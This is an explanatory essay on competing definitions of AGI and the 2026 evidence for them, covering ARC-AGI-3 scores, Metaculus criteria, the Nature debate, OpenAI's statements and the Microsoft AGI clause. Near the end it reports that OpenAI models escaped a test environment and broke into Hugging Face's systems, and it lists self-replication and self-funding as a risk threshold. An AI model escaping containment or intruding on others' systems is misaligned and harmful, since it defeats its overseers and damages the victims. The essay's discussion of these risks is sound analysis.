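François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess program may play very well because its programmers built in knowledge of chess, or because it practised on millions of games. Neither would help it learn a different game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

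His ARC-AGI tests put this into practice. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, holds a yearly contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's results page lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, which ran without those limits.

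ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By the autumn, the results looked very different:

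| Model | Released (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Some of the rise since spring therefore came from the change in harness. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so most of the improvement on the standard test came from the model.

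ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its tests, the foundation measures efficiency by the number of moves, and it had expected people to keep their advantage. But with its provider's settings, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It was far less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people for more than 1,000 attempts at a game, including bonuses.

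ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. If AGI means being able to learn any human skill, then a system that fails at simple games isn't AGI, but one that succeeds has shown only that it can learn those games. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of life.

Contest entries give another reason for caution. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), far fewer than a chatbot has, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A respectable score therefore doesn't require anything like general intelligence. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model, and credits many separate design and training choices, such as having the agent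 keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Such a score partly reflects the builder's skill, which is close to Chollet's original complaint about chess programs.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Achievement in the world

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines AGI more practically, as a combination of chips, software and perhaps remotely operated robots that can independently do the kinds of things ambitious adults do. His examples are founding and running companies, doing research and development, learning new skills, and using an unfamiliar robot after very little practice.

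This definition counts the harness as part of the system, so nobody has to decide whether using saved notes is cheating. Its drawback is that it has no score. The evidence would be a track record, and a track record of running a company takes years to build.

Current models do some of what Byrnes lists. They prove important theorems and learn new games quickly. But people chose the theorems and supervised the Bun translation, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. No system has shown anything like the independence Byrnes describes.

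### Questions for forecasters

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when events will happen, and the site later scores their predictions. A question about AGI therefore has to say in advance exactly what will count. The site has two well-known ones, both from 2020. The easier asks when a single system will be "weakly general", which means meeting all four of these conditions:

| Condition for weakly general AI | Status |
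|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Models have passed shorter tests |
| Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | GPT-4 came close in 2023, with 87.5%; newer models very probably pass |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Models have the ability; the limit on training data is a problem |
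| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Not clearly shown under these conditions |

The harder question, about "general" AI, has four more demanding conditions:

| Condition for general AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | Not shown; Jones and Bergen's games lasted five minutes |
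| Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions | Not shown |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | Models reach the average; errors in the answer key make some subjects harder to pass |
| Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt | Very probably within reach, but developers now report harder tests |

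The pronoun test uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to know that "it" is the trophy.

Each question resolves only when a system meets the last of its conditions. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI becomes able to meet each one, the earliest possible date is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

So if models met three conditions by 2025 but couldn't build the car until 2035, the forecast for "general AI" should be 2035 or later, even if AI had taken over most office work by then.

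The conditions no longer match the ordinary meaning of AGI, because they are too easy in some respects and too strict in others. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths in 2023, well above the question's guide score of 600, when its mathematics was still weak by today's standards. The limit on training data suits an AI that learns mathematics in some other way and then sits an unfamiliar exam, but language models learn from much of the internet, which contains plenty of SAT papers. Read strictly, the rule could disqualify a model that had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis because its training data included ten SAT exams.

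The 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* raises a similar difficulty. It was a famous obstacle for game-playing AI in 2020 because players must explore a lot before they earn any points. Today's models do well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's July article says that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Whether the missing condition is met may now depend mostly on whether anyone runs the right test. A forecast on either question is useful for predicting when those exact conditions will be met, but we shouldn't read it as a date for AGI in general.

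### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that language models already had human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is a different person from the Bergen who ran the Turing test.)

According to the university's account by Erika Johnson, they argue that we recognise general intelligence in people from broad and reasonably deep ability, and should apply the same standard to machines. We don't expect anyone to know everything or master every field. People misremember things and are still intelligent, so making things up shouldn't disqualify a model. Lacking a body shouldn't either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

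The four sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that models had already met the first two tiers, and that this was enough to count as AGI.

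The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. A schoolchild has general intelligence but couldn't do most adult jobs, so a model could have it too and still fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, accuse the four of weakening the definition. They point to a 2007 account by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Benchmarks, they say, are easy to game and tell us little about how a model copes with unfamiliar or uncertain situations. They also cite studies in which AI could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in typical occupations. (Gary Marcus is also among the many authors of *A Definition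 of AGI*, which put GPT-5 well short of the threshold.)

Their best example compares how people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. This difference would matter to anyone who relied on the answers.

The Unique Games proof has since weakened another part of the reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly rapid recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems had been merely obscure. The proof settled a central question with a construction that startled a specialist. The reply's remark that models depend heavily on people to set tasks and check results has held up better.

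In *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain language models' behaviour without assuming intelligence, because we know they predict the next token by statistical optimisation. He says we have no such alternative explanation for human thinking. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

This standard seems impossible to meet. Any program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, however clever the program is, and if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the test too. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it found a particular proof. Bergen makes the related point that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

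Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* also rejects judging intelligence by what a system does. It describes intelligence as an inner state that allows someone to raise and resolve doubts. If that is right, no score in this section could establish AGI, and the other definitions measure something else.

### Definitions and current status

"Superseded" marks a status that rests on a model its developer has since replaced.

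| Definition | Deciding evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (Turing) | Interrogators can't reliably identify the person | Met in five-minute chats in March 2025 by GPT-4.5 with a persona (superseded); not shown for long, adversarial tests |
| Economic work (OpenAI's Charter) | AI autonomously outperforms people at most valuable work | Not shown; current models fell short in Epoch AI's November test |
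| Graded levels (Morris and colleagues) | Rank among skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks | "Emerging" in 2023, based on ChatGPT and its rivals (superseded) |
| Ten-domain profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in all ten domains | Not met; 57% for GPT-5 in October 2025 (superseded) |
| Cognitive framework (Google DeepMind) | Place within the human range on ten abilities | Published in March 2026 without scores |
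| Learning new tasks (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown in general; on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its provider's settings and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard harness with 81.2% |
| Achievement in the world (Byrnes) | A record of independent success at ambitious adult projects | Not met |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system meets all four conditions | Most of the abilities shown, partly by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 (superseded); the full set not clearly met |
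| General AI (Metaculus) | One system meets all four harder conditions | Not met; the robot and the two-hour Turing test are the clearest gaps |
| Human-level general intelligence (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | Broad ability up to expert level | Met in early 2026, according to the four, by the models of that time (superseded); critics dispute the standard |

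## Why do people who use the same models disagree about AGI?

In September 2026, OpenAI's two best-known executives gave very different impressions of whether AGI mattered. Sam Altman appeared on the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, which Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September. The Australian publication Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said it didn't matter whether anyone declared AGI, but also that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

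Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Altman had earlier told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" (*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*).

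So the two men differ mostly over whether the term "AGI" is worth using. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that August he said the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). He doesn't seem to doubt the technology. The day before the Astra launch, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

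### When AGI had legal consequences

For years, OpenAI could not have treated the word "AGI" so casually, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the story from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received a licence to some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

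The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The sum was precise, but someone would still have had to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would decide too early, according to Fortune (2025).

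In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but it would have access to the models until 2032 even if the models reached AGI.

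The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era in September 2026 without legal consequences, whereas a formal declaration a year earlier could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

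### Two users who say AGI is here

Some users had reached Brockman's conclusion months before he did. On 7 January, Willison (2026) quoted the novelist Robin Sloan's essay "AGI is here (and I feel fine)". Sloan stresses the word "general". Researchers trained earlier landmark systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, for one purpose each, whereas language models can respond to almost anything. Sloan considers that breadth enough for AGI, and thinks we will never know exactly which release first qualified. Because this standard depends on breadth much more than quality, models from several years ago might well meet it too.

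*AGI is Here* (2026), a LessWrong post from late February, has a more explicit standard. Its author, who calls himself Gordon in the comments, lists what he would probably have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2:

1. It can think, including reasoning in new ways.
2. It can plan, including actions nobody has envisioned before.
3. It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals it sets itself.
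4. It is flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

He had used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for a little over two weeks and thought it was hard to deny that they met the first three criteria. The fourth was debatable because they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich. He mainly blamed their harnesses, and expected current models to manage it after a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics. He called this "minimum viable AGI", a system just general enough to deserve the name.

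One critic pointed out that Gordon mostly used the models for coding, which their developers had designed them for, and that the models were much less competent at other tasks. Another complained that he gave no examples for the first three criteria. A third argued that AGI is the opposite of narrow AI, so it can't have exceptions. On this view, even a useful system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can.

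Gordon replied that readers could try the models themselves, and that most seemed to agree with him. A commenter who disagreed completely said he had stayed silent because he didn't want to debate, and suspected that others had done the same. Another weakness of the list, which the critics didn't mention, is that Gordon wrote it in 2026, after using the models, so it is a reconstruction of what he would have said in 2018.

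### Combining uneven abilities

Most people in these arguments accept that the models are excellent at some things and poor at others. They still have to turn that mixture into a yes or no. Suppose a model has ten abilities, nine scored at 100 and one at 10, and compare it with a model that scores 85 on all ten:

| Way of combining the scores | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91 | 85 |
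| Geometric mean | 79 | 85 |
| Minimum | 10 | 85 |

The uneven model's geometric mean is (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) = 10^1.9 ≈ 79. If the threshold for AGI were 80, the uneven model would pass on the average but fail on the other two measures. People could agree on all twenty scores and still disagree about which model was closer to AGI.

Even the average depends on how we divide the abilities. If we split the weak ability into five narrower ones, each scored at 10, the uneven model's average drops from 91 to 68, although the model hasn't changed.

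The best way to combine the scores depends on what the model has to do. A programmer who works alongside the uneven model can supply the tenth ability himself, so the average is a reasonable guide to how much it helps him. If the model has to run a company by itself, and the company needs all ten abilities, the minimum is a better guide. This explains much of the argument under *AGI is Here*. Gordon was delegating code and could step in when necessary, while one of his critics used Steven Byrnes's definition, under which the test is whether AI could found and run a company.

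Two models with the same score for an ability can also differ a lot in how consistently they perform from one attempt to the next. According to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an AGI to be reasonably consistent as well as broad.

Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3% and always gets the rest right. The second has a 3% chance of failing any question, independently on each try. If we ask every question ten times and count only those a model gets right every time, the first still scores 97%, but the second drops to about 74% (0.97^10). If one success in ten is enough, the second scores almost 100%, while the first still scores 97%.

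Someone who judges models by their best result, such as proving a theorem, would be more impressed by the second model. An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised would probably prefer the first, because its failures are predictable.

### Heaps and clouds

People would probably still argue about AGI even if models were equally good at everything, because the term is vague. It has clear cases on either side and borderline cases in between. Philosophers illustrate this vagueness with the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. But if it never does, no amount of sand is a heap.

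The same argument works for AI:

1. GPT-2 was not AGI.
2. If a model is not AGI, then a very slightly better one is not AGI either.
3. Therefore no series of slight improvements can produce AGI.

If we started with a system that everyone would call AGI and repeatedly made it very slightly worse, we could "prove" that GPT-2 was AGI. The assumption that a very slight difference can't change whether a model is AGI must be wrong somewhere, but it looks right for any particular pair of models. Frequent releases make this problem more noticeable, because it is hard to say that a new model is AGI when the slightly worse one released a few weeks earlier wasn't.

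Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second step. Some think there is an exact boundary that we can't find. Sloan writes as if this were true when he says we'll never know when AGI arrived. Others think borderline cases have no right answer, because people have never used the word precisely enough to create one. If so, two careful users could give opposite verdicts on Astra without either being wrong.

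A commenter on Gordon's post borrowed a comparison from Toby Ord, in which some friends hike up a mountain covered in cloud. The air gets misty, and later they can hardly see. Exactly when they entered the cloud may not matter, except that people in a cloud need to take precautions, such as roping themselves together.

The comparison is helpful because the hikers can decide when to use the rope without agreeing on where the cloud begins. But it oversimplifies AGI. Visibility is a single quantity, so the hikers could at least agree on which of two places was foggier. Models have uneven abilities, as in the table above, so people may not even agree on which model is further along.

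Vagueness was a bigger problem for OpenAI and Microsoft, because a contract needs a definite answer. The $100 billion test would have provided one by measuring profit, which is easier to define precisely than intelligence.

### Moving the goalposts, or learning from the test

The Decoder reports Altman as saying that "a lot of people" would have considered systems like GPT-4 to be AGI ten years earlier, whereas people now see "a nice little chatbot". The article connects this with the "AI effect", which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up as "AI is anything that has not been done yet."

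If critics reject every test as soon as a model passes it, no achievement can ever change their minds. But passing a test sometimes reveals that it was easier than people thought. Suppose we initially give a system a 10% chance of being AGI, and an AGI would pass the test 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is AGI once it has passed:

P = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

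Here f is the chance that a non-AGI system would pass the test. Passing raises the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to 91% if f is 1%, but only to 17% if f is 50%. Someone who discovers that f is much higher than expected should stop relying on the test.

People who reject a test after a machine passes it need separate evidence that the machine falls short. GPT-4.5, for example, passed five-minute Turing tests but was unreliable at technical work. That unreliability was a good reason to stop trusting short conversations as a test. Anyone who stopped trusting them only because a machine had passed was moving the goalposts.

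Critics can also avoid the accusation by stating a test's limits in advance. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, so it wasn't changing its standard when it refused to call Astra AGI in September.

Enthusiasts can also change the definition of AGI, making it easier to meet. Gordon acknowledges that people often expect AGI to learn continually and to operate robots, but his "minimum viable" version requires neither. OpenAI's Charter covers all kinds of economically valuable work and requires AI to outperform people. In October 2025, Fortune summarised OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical jobs and only requires AI to match people.

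Writing criteria down early prevents both kinds of shift, but it also prevents people from correcting a bad test. Metaculus's questions from 2020, for example, remain open pending the required run of *Montezuma's Revenge*. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old criteria on record, report when models meet them, and explain any new ones separately.

### Who benefits from a verdict

OpenAI has financial reasons to say that AGI has arrived. According to Information Age, the company was worth more than $852 billion in September and was preparing to go public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Jensen Huang, who also announced that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner.

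Altman's dismissal could also be convenient, because a company can't easily fail to deliver something it calls irrelevant. Brockman's claim is hard to disprove for a different reason. He suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this model, which, as Bauschard notes, is a prediction about how people will remember Astra rather than a test it passed.

Siegler thinks the declaration was a mistake even as publicity, because it encouraged people to expect the world to change overnight and could worsen the backlash against AI.

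Commercial interests can't explain Gordon's verdict. He wanted to alarm people so that they would act in ways that might reduce the risk of catastrophe. One critic thought AGI was not close and that posts like Gordon's did more harm than good. The critic and a friend had partly withdrawn from the site because its constant warnings were bad for their mental health. Academics who have spent years criticising claims about AI have reputations at stake, as do people who predicted that AGI was near.

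These motives are a reason to give less weight to unsupported verdicts and more to evidence that others can check, though they don't show that anyone is wrong. Huang's statement that AGI has arrived adds almost nothing to what we know about Astra, but a list of tasks Astra completed or failed would be informative no matter who published it.

### What more evidence could settle

Two people who disagree about AGI may disagree about what a model can do or about what "AGI" means. To find out which, each can list the tasks the model can do, how reliably, and with how much help, without using the term. Experiments can show who is right if the lists differ, but more experiments probably won't help if the lists match and the two people still disagree about AGI.

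Walsh made a claim of the first kind when he said he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Researchers can test that by giving Astra and a group of eight-year-olds the same simple tasks. But even if Astra failed some of them, Gordon could accept the results and still say the model was general enough.

Gordon's claim that the harness was holding the models back is also testable. Researchers could keep the model fixed, improve its memory and tools, and see which failures disappear. They could also check whether his impression holds outside programming by giving the same model to nurses, lawyers and shop managers. These results might change many people's verdicts, since some disagree only because they have seen the model do different work.

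Evidence can't settle how much a missing ability should count, or whether AGI should mean matching an average adult, an expert or everything humans can do. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's Charter contains a value judgement about which work is economically valuable. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Science Friday that even people don't really have general intelligence, only specific kinds suited to their environments.

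### Several thresholds instead of one

If much of the dispute is about the word, it may be better to ask several narrower questions. A commenter on *AGI is Here* proposed four, and thought in February that models had met none of them. The right-hand column suggests what evidence would help to settle each:

| Threshold | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| A model can copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay for its own computing | A contained test of the whole sequence |
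| A model can replace a junior remote office worker in most tasks | Long trials with many different employers |
| A model can replace a junior AI researcher at a leading laboratory | Research projects completed without human rescue |
| Many copies working together could rival a criminal organisation or, with enough copies, a small state | Contained tests of the component skills, since a full test would be dangerous |

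These questions are more useful than "Is it AGI?" because a model can cross one threshold without crossing the others, and each calls for a different response. The first is mainly a security problem, while the second matters most to workers and employers. They also make partial progress easier to describe. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That is relevant to the first threshold, but it is not the same as surviving independently and covering their own costs.

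Narrower thresholds still have borderline cases. People will argue about what counts as a junior worker, just as METR and Anthropic differed over whether to describe an estimated speed-up of 1.97 as less than 2 or roughly 2. Defining a set of levels also leaves open which one is AGI. In January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and recommended OpenAI's own five levels as more specific, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He admitted that, for each level, you could find people who would call it AGI.
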